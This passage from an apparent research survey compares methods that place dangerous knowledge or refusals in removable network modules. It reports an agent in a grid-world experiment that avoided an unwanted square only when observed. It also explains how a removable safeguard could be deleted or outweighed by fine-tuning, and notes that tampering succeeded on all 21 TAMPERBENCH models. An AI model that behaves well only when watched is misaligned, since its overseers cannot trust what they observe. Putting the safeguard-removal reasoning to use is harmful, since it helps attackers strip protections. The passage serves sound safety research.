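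The optimizer also affected forgetting. Sparse memory fine-tuning caused less forgetting than the alternatives when all of them used AdamW. Switching to plain gradient descent reduced its forgetting further, but did not help full fine-tuning or LoRA in the same way. This fits the earlier finding that Adam enlarges small gradients and so spreads a change over more weights.

*Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) makes a similar argument for mixtures of experts. If the router sends two languages to mostly different experts, a developer can freeze all shared weights and train only the experts that one language uses, with little effect on the other language. That effect grows as the two sets of experts overlap more. Harmful and harmless requests in the same language probably share far more experts than two languages do.

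Sparse memory fine-tuning might protect refusals from later harmless training, although Lin and colleagues tested only factual knowledge and general skills. The protection would depend on the background text. If that were ordinary web text, the model would rarely retrieve a slot it uses only to refuse harmful requests. The slot would then score highly if a new batch retrieved it, and training could overwrite it. Adding harmful requests to the background batches would lower the slot's score and make it less likely to be overwritten.

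### Activation functions and gates

No published study appears to have compared any of these methods across activation functions or gates. Cloud and colleagues used GELU in their story model and ReLU in small image and game-playing networks, but these models differ in nearly everything else. The models in the selective-masking and GRAM experiments have plain MLPs with two matrices. The memory layer has a SiLU gate, which Lin and colleagues took from an earlier design.

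Roland and colleagues came closest to an architectural comparison when they built the removable parts either as small MLPs or as LoRA adapters. They trained 100-million-parameter models with each type of module, once with GRAM and once by fine-tuning a frozen general model. The type of module made little difference, less than the training method did. A LoRA adapter has no activation function of its own, so this result is weak evidence that the nonlinearity inside the module is not important.

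The effect of the activation function is probably modest. On labelled text, the mask sets the relevant gradients to zero regardless of the activation function. Unlabelled text has no mask, so the designated neurons get a gradient from anything that activates them. Neurons that specialize in virology could be inactive on a cooking recipe under ReLU, but under GELU or SiLU they would learn a little from it, and deleting them would slightly change the model's predictions for it. Selective masking limits the damage from deletion by training the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off.

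A result from Cloud and colleagues suggests that zeros can help separate what a network learns. They trained an image network to store the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its internal code and 5 to 9 in the other. Routing produced a clean split only when combined with a penalty that pushed the numbers in the code towards zero. The code came from a linear layer, so the sparsity came from the penalty, not from ReLU. A direct test would repeat the English and Spanish experiment with ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU, and compare how much unlabelled Spanish leaks into the rest of each network.

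### Removable capabilities and removable safeguards

All of these methods make part of a network easy to remove, and whether that improves safety depends on what the part contains. If it contains a dangerous capability, a developer can delete it before releasing the model. Anyone who wants the capability back must then find suitable data and train the model on it, which took 92 million tokens of biology text in the Wikipedia experiment. Deleting a part that contains a safeguard requires no data or training, and it leaves the dangerous capability in place.

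GRAM suggests that such a deletion could leave the model's general performance unchanged. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's contribution from zero to full strength, the corresponding capability returned to normal and performance on general text stayed the same. Refusals stored in a module would presumably fade as someone turned it down. Absorption would make this problem worse, because refusals that the developer never labelled would also tend to collect in the module and disappear with it.

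Cloud and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments that routed behaviours instead of knowledge. They trained an agent to walk to either of two squares in a small grid world, one wanted and one unwanted, and routed each behaviour to its own expert. They could see which square the agent had reached in only some of the episodes. Keeping only the expert for the wanted square gave good behaviour even when they had labels for just 5 percent of the squares. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the unwanted square only when someone could check. But the routed network would pursue the unwanted square if someone kept the other expert.

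Ordinary safeguards offer little security against people who have the weights, since at least one form of tampering worked on each of the 21 models in TAMPERBENCH. A removable safeguard would still make attacks easier, and it would avoid the loss of general ability that can make a tampered model less useful.

### Ways to protect a removable safeguard

The danger is much smaller for a model that users reach only through its developer's servers, because users can't delete a module they have no access to. The developer can also check the module's weights against a stored checksum before every deployment. A separate safety module might then be an advantage, because the developer could inspect it, freeze it during later training and restore it if it changed. Even if the checksum matches, though, fine-tuning the rest of the network on a customer's data could strengthen the tendency to comply until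 it outweighs the refusal module, much as harmless training seemed to do in the Llama and Qwen models. The developer would therefore still have to test the model's answers. The checksum also gives no protection if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

Another idea is to entangle the safeguard with useful skills, so that deleting it damages the model. GRAM's results show that a network can come to depend on its modules. When Roland and colleagues switched on a random module for every batch of general text, deleting all the modules lowered the compute ratio on such text to 0.79, compared with about 0.93 at moderate settings. An attacker would lose little, since the remaining model would be as good as one that had completed 79 percent of its training. The damage may also be easy to repair. In the virology experiment, deletion did far more damage to performance on ordinary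 text, and a few dozen training steps undid nearly all of it. Stronger entanglement would require the safeguard and the skills to share the same weights. Ordinary fine-tuning already produces something like that, and the result is hard to audit.

This asymmetry is a reason to use removable parts for what a model shouldn't know, and refusals for the rest. Someone who strips the refusals from a published model then gains little in the subjects the developer has removed. This works best for specialized knowledge that few users need. It doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt. Filtered models have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to share it. Removal also doesn't help when the harm comes from how knowledge is used rather than from the knowledge itself. For example, a model that can write a polite letter has most of what it needs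 to write a threatening one, and no developer could remove that ability and still have a useful model.
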